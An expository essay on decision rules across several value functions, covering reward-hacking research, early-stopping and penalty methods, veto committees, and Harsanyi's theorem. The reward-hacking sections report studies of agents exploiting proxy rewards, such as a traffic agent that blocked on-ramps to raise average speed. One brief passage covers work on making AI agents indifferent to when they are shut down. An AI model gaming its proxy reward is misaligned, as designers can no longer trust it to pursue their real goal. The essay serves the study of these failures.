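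A hostile or faulty function is a more serious problem because, by Gordan's theorem, adding a single gradient can eliminate every direction that improves all the functions. Hu and colleagues simulated ten clients training an image classifier together, each on different data, and added an attacker that submitted the reverse of one client's gradient with some noise. The shortest-vector method put a weight of nearly one half on each of the two opposed gradients. These almost cancelled, so the steps became tiny and training made little progress.

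They cap the weight that any one gradient can receive. Take ten gradients equal to (1, 0) and an eleventh equal to (−1, 0). Without a cap, the shortest vector is zero. With a cap of one fifth, it is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 0) = (0.6, 0). The guarantee then applies to the average of the five smallest gains, here (−1 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.6, rather than to the smallest gain.

In the simulation, capping greatly improved the clients' accuracy during the attack and made little difference without one. But the capped directions often lowered some of the functions, and tighter caps made these conflicts worse. A cap is reasonable when the dissenting function probably comes from an attacker or a fault. But if the eleventh function is the true one, each step the cap permits makes things worse.

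## Optimising a reward until the first veto

Reinforcement learning agents usually optimise a single proxy reward and don't look for policy changes that improve every candidate reward. If the designers can bound how far the true reward might be from the proxy, they can still use the unanimity rule to decide when the agent should stop optimising.

### Policies as points in a polytope

In this setting the options are policies. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of a state (the agent's situation) and an action. A policy's value is its expected total reward, called its return.

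Suppose the town buys a robot to look after its orchard. Every hour the robot waters, prunes or waits, for a proxy reward of 3, 2 or 0. Each hour counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so the weights of all the hours add up to 10. A policy's occupancy measure records how much of this total goes to each action in each state. If the robot waters 60 percent of the time and prunes the rest, its occupancy measure is (6, 4, 0), and its return is 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26.

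A policy's return is the dot product of the rewards and its occupancy measure. Every reward function therefore defines a linear function of the occupancy measure, just as expected value is a linear function of a lottery's probabilities.

The robot's possible occupancy measures form a triangle with corners at (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). In most environments, actions also affect which state comes next, so linear equations link the visits to each state with the arrivals from other states. The solutions with no negative entries form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Karwowski and colleagues show that its corners come from policies that never act at random. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions, so 512 states and four actions give 1,536.

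Part of a reward function has no effect on how it ranks policies. For example, adding 1 to all three of the robot's rewards adds 10 to the return of every policy. Subtracting the average reward of 5/3 leaves the projected reward, (4/3, 1/3, −5/3), which is parallel to the triangle. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if their projected rewards point in the same direction.

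### Different rewards disagree somewhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, over all policies that may act at random, a pair avoids this only if one function gives every policy the same return or the two functions rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first case.)

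The reason is that from a point inside the polytope, the agent can move a little in any direction. If the angle between the projected rewards is φ, the two functions disagree about a fraction φ/π of these directions. At one degree, they disagree about one direction in 180. They still disagree if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets contains a small region where the agent can move in any direction.

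If two admissible value functions rank policies differently, each will therefore sometimes veto changes that the other counts as improvements. They may still agree about most changes, and many of their disagreements are harmless. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies that the agent would never find. They note that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change while learning its job, so it hardly matters that its reward function would rate that policy badly.

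If the agent has only finitely many policies, reward functions can differ without conflicting. In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never conflicts with the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic does conflict with it, because it rates cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

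If actions can be random, even the first proxy conflicts with the true reward again. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.6 scores 0.6 on both, while cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two functions rank these options in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such a harmless partner exists for any reward function when the set of policies is finite. Gradually turning the reward function until it points the opposite way reverses every ranking, so some pair of policies must be the first to swap. When that pair ties, the new function differs from the original but contradicts none of its rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair ties at the same moment, and the new function is constant.

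### A test that covers every candidate

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues take as candidates all reward functions whose projections lie within an angle θ of the projected proxy. They give an exact test for whether a change of policy is safe under all of them. It follows in four steps:

1. Let d be the change in the occupancy measure, L the length of the projected proxy, and β the angle between the two. Per unit of distance, the proxy return rises by L × cos β.
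2. The candidate that gains least from the change leans directly away from d, at an angle of β + θ.
3. This candidate's gain is proportional to cos(β + θ), which is not negative as long as β + θ is at most 90 degrees.
4. That condition is the same as cos β ≥ sin θ. So no candidate vetoes the change exactly when the proxy gain per unit of distance is at least L × sin θ.

The theorem is stated for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. At 180 degrees, the candidates include the exact reverse of the proxy, which vetoes every proxy gain. But sin θ is zero there, so the test would approve every gain.

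For the orchard robot, L is about 2.16. Suppose the robot starts with its time divided equally among the three actions, an occupancy measure of (3.3, 3.3, 3.3), and follows the steepest path up the proxy. At first it moves parallel to the projected proxy, and the return under every candidate rises. At (6, 4, 0) it reaches a side of the triangle and no longer waits. From there it can raise the proxy return only by replacing pruning with watering, which gains 0.71 per unit of distance. That is 0.33 × L, and 0.33 is the sine of 19 degrees. If θ is below 19 degrees, the return doesn't fall under any candidate, and the robot ends up watering all the time. If θ is larger, it should stop at (6, 4, 0).

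Suppose the true reward is 2 for watering and 3 for pruning, which is 38 degrees from the proxy. The true return rises from 16.7 at the start to 24 at (6, 4, 0), then falls to 20 if the robot continues until it only waters. With θ set to 40 degrees, the robot stops at (6, 4, 0).

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. Once a step fails the test, every later step fails too, so the agent can stop at the first veto. Their pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round. Among the policies on the path, the stopping point has the highest guaranteed return, provided all the candidates have projections of the same length.

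The stopping rule is stricter than a single comparison with the starting policy, because each step makes the latest policy the new default. With θ at 40 degrees, constant watering scores higher than the robot's starting policy under every candidate, but lower than (6, 4, 0) under some of them, so the rule stops at (6, 4, 0).

### How much reward the rule gives up

To find out how often the true reward falls as an agent optimises a proxy, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in four kinds of small artificial environment:

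- grids that an agent crosses to reach a final square
- grids with a cliff that the agent can slip over
- environments with up to 512 states and random transitions
- branching trees

In each environment they drew two reward functions at random and blended them to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They then trained agents with two methods under increasing optimisation pressure, from random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the resulting 30,400 data points. That figure depends on how they chose the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, while the number of states made no clear difference.

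With early stopping there were no drops, although the calculation failed for numerical reasons at 320 data points. The rule set θ from the actual angle between the proxy and the true reward, which designers would not normally know. Stopping early also lost a lot of the true reward, as the table shows for one of the two training methods. The other method gave similar results.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
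|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids with random penalties | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Stopping early can help only if the true return would otherwise have dropped, and even then it can be worse than continuing. On a line fitted to the cases with a drop, stopping early breaks even with continuing when the drop is about a fifth of the range between the worst and best true returns, though individual results vary widely around the line.

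The rule gives up a lot of improvement because a single candidate can stop the agent. Karwowski and colleagues note that continuing just past the stopping point would almost certainly reduce reward under only one candidate, and would increase it under most of the others. Only the candidate that leans directly away from the path is at more than 90 degrees to it.

Even well past that point, vetoes can be rare. On the orchard robot's last stretch, with θ at 40 degrees, the vetoes come from candidates that lean more than 19 degrees towards pruning, which is about a quarter of the candidates if they are spread evenly by angle. In a polytope with 101 dimensions and the same angles, only about one in 100,000 of the candidates at the full 40 degrees would veto, for the same reason that few functions did in the earlier example with 400 budgets.

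A designer who thinks the true reward is equally likely to be any of these candidates should let the agent continue. Stopping makes sense if a drop would be disastrous, or if the proxy's errors are likely to line up with the path, as they may well do because the agent chose the path by looking for high proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

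### When the angle or the forecast is wrong

If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as optimising the proxy without any limit. With θ at 15 degrees, the orchard robot would go on to water all the time, and the true return would fall from 24 to 20. Making θ too large is safe but reduces the reward gained. Even at 89 degrees, the robot can reach (6, 4, 0), because its path up to that point is parallel to the projected proxy.

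An agent does not have to stop permanently at the first veto. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a method for getting better information about the true reward at that point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human preferences to correct the proxy.

The test also relies on correct occupancy measures, which depend on how well the agent predicts the effects of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem of Skalse and colleagues to errors in these predictions. If two models of an environment share a reward function but predict different effects, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

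Small errors lead to small reversals only if the agent doesn't look far ahead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities for what happens next never differ by more than one percentage point. If each step's reward counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the highest possible return is 10, and two models that rank a pair of policies in opposite orders cannot both do so by more than 0.83. If each step's reward counts for 99 percent as much, the highest possible return is 100 and that limit rises to about 50.

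### Penalties for moving away from a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the definition used by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions it visits. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. An agent that optimised average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left cars stuck on the ramps.

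They prove that a new policy is better than the base policy under the true reward if its proxy gain, in standard deviations, is greater than √(1 − r²) times its distance from the base policy. To calculate the distance, they square the change in occupancy for each state and action, divide by the base policy's occupancy, add up the results and take the square root. Karwowski and colleagues use the same test with a different measure of distance, and with cos θ in place of the correlation r, so √(1 − r²) corresponds to sin θ.

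Laidlaw and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty. The agent maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of the distance, so it doesn't stop at a fixed point. They tested this in five environments, including traffic, a simulated pandemic and the training of a language model on human preferences. In all five, optimising the proxy gave a worse true reward than the base policy without the penalty and a better one with it. In the traffic simulation, the true reward in thousands was −2.3 for the base policy, −57 without the penalty, −1.2 with it, and −0.9 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. These results use the penalty strength that worked best under the true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure.

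In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the exact gain under the worst candidate and train the agent to maximise it. In the notation used above, that gain is the distance times cos(β + θ), while the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is the distance times (cos β − sin θ)/cos θ. Both change sign at the same point, so they identify the same policies as improvements, but the older bound understates the gain. For a change parallel to the proxy with θ at 30 degrees, the older bound is 0.58 per unit of distance, while the exact gain is 0.87.

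In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the new method achieved better worst-case returns than the older one. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They chose values from 0.3 to 0.9, which correspond to angles of about 73 to 26 degrees. Too low a value makes the agent overcautious. They reduce this problem by admitting only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration, but that method lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features absent from its training.

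*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also favors limited optimisation, for a different reason. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that fully optimises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with even a little of that information can improve on the present situation.

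A trusted base policy also limits how much the agent can innovate. A correlation over the states and actions that the base policy visits does not constrain the value of any others, so some candidate will rate an action that the base policy never takes as arbitrarily bad. Any policy with even a small chance of taking that action is then vetoed, however much it would raise the proxy return.

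## Single acts, packages of acts and lotteries

The orchard robot's stopping rule tested each step separately. The unanimity rule can give a different result if an agent tests several changes together. Suppose the town is considering a weekly market and closing a lane to traffic. The market would raise the income function by 3 and lower the quiet function by 1, while the lane closure would lower income by 1 and raise quiet by 3. The rule rejects each proposal alone because it lowers one function, but it approves the pair because doing both raises each function by 2.

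This assumes that the values are additive, meaning that the gain from doing both acts is the sum of the separate gains. If the lane is the stallholders' only way in, closing it would eliminate the market's income and the pair would fail.

The town also has to commit to both proposals at once. If it opens the market first and then considers the lane, the market is part of the default. Closing the lane still lowers income by 1, so the income function rules it out, and the loss of quiet from the market remains.

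A package can also pass even if it includes a bad act. The orchard beats the pasture by 2, 1 and 2 points. If the mayor adds a statue that lowers the score on every function by half a point, the package still passes. An agent that approves packages should therefore check whether dropping a part would raise the package's score on every function.

### How much packages can gain

Suppose acts arrive one after another, and each of m value functions rates each act with a gain drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Each value function adds its gains across acts.

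If the agent applies the rule to each act separately:

1. All m gains are positive with probability 1/2^m.
2. A standard normal draw that is known to be positive averages √(2/π), or about 0.8.
3. So each function gains about 0.8/2^m per act offered.

Alternatively, the agent can commit to a policy of taking every act whose gains add up to a positive total:

1. The total of the m gains is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √m.
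2. It is positive half the time, and then averages 0.8 × √m, so the policy gains an average total of 0.4 × √m per act offered.
3. The functions are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share, about 0.4/√m.

| Value functions | Gain per function, act by act | Gain per function, policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.126 |
| 100 | less than one in 10^30 | 0.04 |

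With ten functions and 1,000 acts, the act-by-act agent approves about one act and gains about 0.8 on each function. The policy takes exactly the acts with positive totals across the functions, about 500 of them, and gains about 126 on each function. No policy can give every function more on average, because this one maximises the sum of the gains.

The policy's advantage over approving act by act is smaller when the value functions agree more. With ten functions and a correlation of 1/2 between every pair, approving act by act yields about 0.11 per act and the policy yields about 0.30.

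Before the acts are known, every function rates the policy above doing nothing, so the rule approves it. Once the acts are taken, the outcome can still be worse than doing nothing on some functions. About 40 percent of the policy's acts lower any given one of the ten functions. After 100 acts, each function has about a 3.5 percent chance of being below where it started, and there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one of them is. After 400 acts, the chance that at least one is lower falls to about 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the acts are of similar size. If one act matters a thousand times more than the rest, the others cannot make up for a loss from it.

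The policy also needs a common scale to add up the gains. With any positive weights, the average gain is positive on every function, but its size depends on the weights. With two functions, equal weights give an average gain of about 0.28 per act on each, while weights of 3 and 1 give 0.38 on the first and 0.13 on the second. Choosing weights is equivalent to choosing a complete ranking of acts, a link that Harsanyi's theorem makes precise.

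### Tossing a coin between vetoed acts

If the town can afford only the market or the lane closure, it could toss a coin. The expected gain is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on each function, so the rule allows the toss. Unlike the package, though, either result will be a loss on one function, so the rule would reject it once the coin has landed. The town therefore has to commit to the result before the toss, as it did to the package.

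It may seem odd to prefer a lottery to the default when none of its possible results is preferable to the default. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* presents a puzzle about choice under uncertainty for agents whose preferences are incomplete because they care about several dimensions, and asks whether it shows that rational preferences must be complete. An agent can avoid the oddity by requiring every possible result to pass the rule, but it would then reject nearly every uncertain option, including an orchard that a flood might destroy.

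### The order of approved steps

Each approved step sets a new default, as it did for the orchard robot. Suppose the pasture scores (5, 5) on income and quiet, and two alternatives score (8, 6) and (6, 8). Both are approved, but once the town has adopted either, a veto blocks the other. The final result is path-dependent, meaning it depends on which alternative somebody proposed first.

If the agent continues until the rule approves nothing else on the menu, it ends at an undominated option, but the order of proposals determines which one. Someone who cares mainly about quiet could start by proposing an option worth (5.1, 9). The rule approves it, then rejects both of the other alternatives because they would reduce quiet, so income gains 0.1 when it could have gained 3.

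Measuring every change against the original pasture would not solve this problem. The town could move from (8, 6) to (6, 5.5), which is better than the pasture but worse than what it had. Considering all the options before the first step prevents the problem, although the agent still has to choose among the approved ones.

### A committee whose members hold vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses path dependence to argue that a system can be consistent without maximising any single value function. Its example is a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, but both prefer either topping to plain cheese. The committee would therefore give up cheese for either topping, but like Bewley's agent, it keeps what it has rather than swap one topping for the other.

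This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. It also differs from having a preference that observers haven't discovered.

Such a committee, with one value function per member, can represent any cycle-free preferences over finitely many options. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is two in the pizza example.

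Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders accept only exchanges that don't make them worse off, so each can veto changes to their own holdings. The distribution of wealth depends on past trades and affects what the market does next, even if prices return to where they were. Wentworth left the extension to uncertain outcomes as a conjecture. For one-off preferences between lotteries, a theorem by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok already provides a set of value functions that works like a committee.

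### The case for a contract

Four years later, Wentworth reversed his position. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee whose members each have a veto passes up gains that they all want, and that it could get those gains by signing a contract in advance. In their example, two people share a pizza and rate the options as follows.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
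| Cheese (default) | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and receive three random offers to replace whatever they have. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes prevent them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

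Under the contract, John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. This might leave David with too little anchovy, so each gives up his veto only with some probability, chosen to keep the overall chance of ending with anchovy the same. The contract then only moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both men prefer to mushroom.

Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings. The results, in chances out of 64, are:

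| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Both give them up | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

If David valued anchovy at 3.9 instead of 3, giving up both vetoes for certain would make David slightly worse off. The randomised contract would still help both, whatever values they assign to the toppings, as long as each ranks pepperoni above mushroom.

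Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to what they call strongly incomplete preferences, where the committee prefers B to A but cannot rank a third option C against either. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, a randomised contract can shift probability from A to B.

If the pattern never occurs, the preferences fit a single value function. If C is unranked against both A and B, then A and B must be unranked against each other, since otherwise the pattern would occur. The options therefore fall into groups with no rankings inside a group, and every option in one group ranks the same way against every option in another. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the value function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees will tend to complete their preferences.

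### Testing the premises

The contract has to be binding, because David would want the veto back when he has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. A machine whose designer has fixed its decision rule may be unable to break the contract, but people often can.

David and John also need similar expectations about future offers. If they disagree about how often pepperoni will be offered, they may find no probabilities that both accept, although Wentworth and Lorell note that differing beliefs also make bets and insurance possible. Usually many contracts would help both, as the last two rows of the table show, so they have to bargain over the gains. A contract over many trades is of little use to a committee facing one irreversible choice, such as which of two people a lifeboat should take.

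Wentworth and Lorell point out a tension in their model. The members consider only the pizza on offer when they trade, but they look ahead when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance.

This reflects a disagreement about what consistency requires. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but puts less pressure on systems to avoid path dependence. The other replies that path dependence means passing up free gains, and that very capable AI systems won't do that. The veto committee can't be drained of resources, but it can be path-dependent.

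### Replies from Thornley and Petersen

Elliott Thornley, whose coin-tossing argument came up in the debate about charities, has a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. Thornley hopes to build AI agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they never give anything up to change when it happens. This plan may fail if capable agents complete their preferences.

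Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the usual arguments for completeness rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. These arguments use "money pumps", sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off than it needed to be. An agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

Thornley replies that the contract argument considers only short-sighted vetoes. If an agent with mushroom knows that it will be offered pepperoni after anchovy, it can accept anchovy now and pepperoni later, so it doesn't need a contract. If it doesn't know, it is unaware of missing anything and has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer may still have a reason to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but a designer who wants them incomplete can leave them that way.

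Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley then treats the unknown offers as a lottery. Suppose David and John have mushroom, anchovy is on offer, and pepperoni will follow with probability p. John's expected value from accepting both is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom. If p is at least one half, John doesn't need to veto. If p is lower, accepting lowers John's expected value, so refusing is not a mistake by John's values. This is a good answer for a single decision. Over many decisions, though, John could accept some losses in exchange for concessions from David, as the contract provides.

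Petersen (2023) turns the first reply into a general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent considers whole plans and follows any acceptable plan that was not dominated earlier by another available plan. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain.

Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion of preferences to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. Suppose A+ is better than A, B+ is better than B, and the agent cannot rank A-options against B-options. Offered A, A+ and B, it may take B today and A+ tomorrow, so it doesn't prefer B to A+. It isn't indifferent either, because an indifferent agent would always choose B+ from a menu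 of A+, B and B+, while this agent might choose A+.

Petersen also considers agents that discover new options over time. Their earlier choices can limit later ones, because they must not choose an option worse than one they turned down. But if they can compare options only within classes and not across them, at least one option from each class always remains open, so they are never permanently confined to one class.

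In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the opposing view that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. Replying to Thornley, Gustafsson argues that an agent that has given up A for B has no reason to refuse a worse version of A, since A is no longer available. In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) discusses the philosopher Andreou's answer to this kind of problem, that rationality may require people to choose against their preferences to avoid defeating themselves. Engineers can probably make a machine keep to a plan, which is what matters in its case.

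These replies defend incomplete preferences but not the unanimity rule. Petersen's agent may follow any undominated plan, so it could build the houses on the pasture despite the veto. To keep the rule's guarantee, the agent can apply the rule once to whole plans, with its current way of acting as the default, and commit to an undominated plan among those that pass. It then gets the gains from contracts, and its expected value is at least as high as before on every admissible value function.

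If the agent knows what offers to expect and can randomise, such a plan maximises some weighted sum of the value functions. The agent's later behaviour will look much like that of an agent with complete preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell predict. Petersen's results matter most when the agent meets options that the plan didn't cover. It then has no plan to follow and needs a new decision, which any one of the value functions can block.

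## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights behind a complete ranking

An agent that commits to an undominated plan often ends up maximising a weighted sum of its value functions. John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that an agent must also have such weights if it ranks every pair of lotteries by expected value and never overrules its value functions when they agree.

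Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members. But the mathematics doesn't depend on who holds the value functions, so they can equally be the candidates in one agent's admissible set. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each value function in the set rates a lottery by its expected value.
2. The agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some function u of its own.
3. If no function in the set rates lottery p below lottery q, u doesn't either.

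It follows that u = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b, where v₁, v₂, … are the value functions, the weights a₁, a₂, … are non-negative, and the constant b does not affect the ranking. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, also state a weaker version, in which the agent only has to be indifferent between two options when every function in the set gives them equal value. In that case u is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative.

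### A proof with two functions

In the town with the riverside pasture, the orchard scores 1 higher than the pasture on the income function and 2 higher on the quiet function, while the houses score 4 higher on income and 3 lower on quiet. Suppose the planner's own function u gives the pasture 0, the orchard 1 and the houses some number h.

1. Plot each change from one lottery to another as a point, with its income gain on one axis and its quiet gain on the other. By premise 1, mixing two changes gives a point on the line between them. Every change also has a reverse, so the points fill an area around zero.
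2. Two changes with the same income gain and the same quiet gain must have the same gain on u. Otherwise, an even mix of one change and the reverse of the other would be neutral on both functions but not on u, which premise 3 rules out.
3. By premise 2, the gain on u also mixes in proportion, so it equals a₁ times the income gain plus a₂ times the quiet gain. The changes that leave u the same lie on a straight line through zero, with improvements on one side and losses on the other.
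4. By premise 3, no loss on u lies in the quadrant where neither function falls. The line therefore separates that quadrant from the losses, which is possible only if neither a₁ nor a₂ is negative.

With more functions, the line becomes a hyperplane, and the last step uses a general theorem about separating convex sets.

In the example, the orchard gives a₁ + 2a₂ = 1 and the houses give 4a₁ − 3a₂ = h. So a₁ = (3 + 2h)/11 and a₂ = (4 − h)/11, and h must lie between −1.5 and 4. A planner who ranks the houses and the orchard equally (h = 1) has weights of 5/11 and 3/11, so three points of income are worth five points of quiet to that planner.

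If h were 5, the weight on quiet would be −1/11. The planner would then prefer a lottery with a one-in-four chance of houses and a three-in-four chance of pasture to the orchard, because the lottery's value would be 5/4 and the orchard's is 1. But the lottery only matches the orchard on income and is 2.75 points worse on quiet.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain more intuitively why the theorem leads to a sum. In their example, Ann and Bob each receive either a fruit they like or a coconut, which neither likes. One coin toss gives both of them the fruit they like or both a coconut. Another decides which of them gets the fruit and which gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of the fruit in both tosses, so by premise 3 the tosses are equally good. Compared with two coconuts, the value of pleasing both people must then equal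 the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

In their example, Ann's weight is the value the agent gives to Ann getting her best outcome and Bob his worst, on a scale from 0, where both get their worst, to 1, where both get their best.

### Doubts about the premises

People who care about equality may reject the step with the two coin tosses, since they would rather Ann and Bob had the same luck. Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to doubt premise 3 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The objection is much weaker when the value functions are rival hypotheses about one agent's values, because only one hypothesis is true and the two tosses are the same lottery under every hypothesis.

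Premise 2 is easier to doubt. Maximising the minimum rating ranks everything and satisfies premise 3, but it isn't a weighted sum. If the minimum is taken over expected ratings, the outcomes (8, 0) and (0, 8) both score 0, but a coin toss between them scores 4. That violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society could reasonably have such a preference, because tossing a coin is fairer than picking a winner.

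The theorem also assumes that all the functions use the same probabilities, which is often false when they belong to different people.

### Refusing to choose weights

An agent that meets the three premises has weights, even if no one chose them deliberately. An agent that refuses to choose weights is left with the unanimity rule. If no value function rates an option below the default, no weighted sum does either. If one function does rate it below the default, so does the weighted sum that puts all the weight on that function. Under the rule, the agent therefore accepts only options that rank at least as high as the default for every choice of weights.

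If w is the weight on income and 1 − w the weight on quiet, the net gain from building the houses is 4w − 3(1 − w) = 7w − 3. The houses are better than the pasture if w is above 3/7 and worse if it is below. A planner who follows the unanimity rule doesn't have to decide whether w is above 3/7, but can't build the houses.

The weights also have to stay the same across decisions. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that, in reinforcement learning, the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. Changing the weights between decisions can lead to a worse result on every value function. For example, a planner might give income three times the weight of quiet when deciding about the pasture, and quiet three times the weight of income when deciding about the main square. A pasture project that gains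 1 on income and loses 2 on quiet is approved, since 3 − 2 = 1. A project for the square that loses 2 on income and gains 1 on quiet is also approved, since −2 + 3 = 1. Together, the two projects lose 1 on income and 1 on quiet.

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts on everyone's preferences. It argues that people who dislike adding up utilities should accept it, since any alternative can lead the AI to make a choice that is bad for everyone. This is true of alternatives that rank every lottery by expected value, but not of the unanimity rule. An AI that follows that rule can do without a weighted sum and still never make a change that is bad for everyone, because it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

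### Which weights

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. They also depend on the units: if the income function is divided by ten, its weight must be ten times larger to produce the same ranking, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. Sometimes several sets of weights produce the same ranking. For example, if the value functions include income, quiet and their average, putting all the weight on the average is the same as splitting it equally between income and quiet.

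Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add axioms that determine the weights. These axioms require the planner to treat all individuals alike and limit which facts about other options may affect a comparison. In two versions of their theorem, the planner rescales each function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, then adds the functions with equal weights. One version takes the worst and best from the current menu, and the other takes them from all possible options, available or not.

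With only the pasture, the orchard and the houses, the orchard scores 0.25 on income and 1 on quiet, for a total of 1.25. The houses score 1 and 0. Now suppose an airport is also possible, with the same income as the houses and a quiet score of −13. The quiet scale then runs from −13 to 7, and the houses' quiet score of 2 becomes 0.75. Their total rises to 1.75, while the orchard's stays at 1.25. If the scale covers all possible options, the planner should build the houses even if nobody intends to build the airport. An agent that adopts such a rule has therefore made a substantive choice about values, even though the axioms look impartial. (Exchange rates between moral theories raise the same difficulty.)

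### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a justification for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up functions representing people's rankings of lotteries without showing that these functions measure welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen's verdict that it is "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense".

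Suppose Ana and Ben each have a value function equal to the square root of their welfare, and rank lotteries by its expected value. Each would then prefer a welfare of 36 for certain, with an expected value of 6, to an even chance of 0 or 100, with an expected value of 5. If one of them has a welfare of 100 and the other 0, their value functions sum to 10 and their total welfare is 100. If both have 36, their value functions sum to 12 and their total welfare is 72. A planner who adds up the value functions with equal weights therefore chooses the outcome with less total welfare.

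Harsanyi replied that a planner who uses these functions to represent people's interests while refusing to call them welfare is only hiding that the policy is utilitarian. Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, arguing that before decision theory, talk of well-being didn't settle whether one gain was, for example, twice as large as another. Choices between lotteries give one way to settle this, so on this view the disagreement is mostly about the meaning of a word. Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports only a weighted sum of people's welfare and doesn't show that everyone counts equally.

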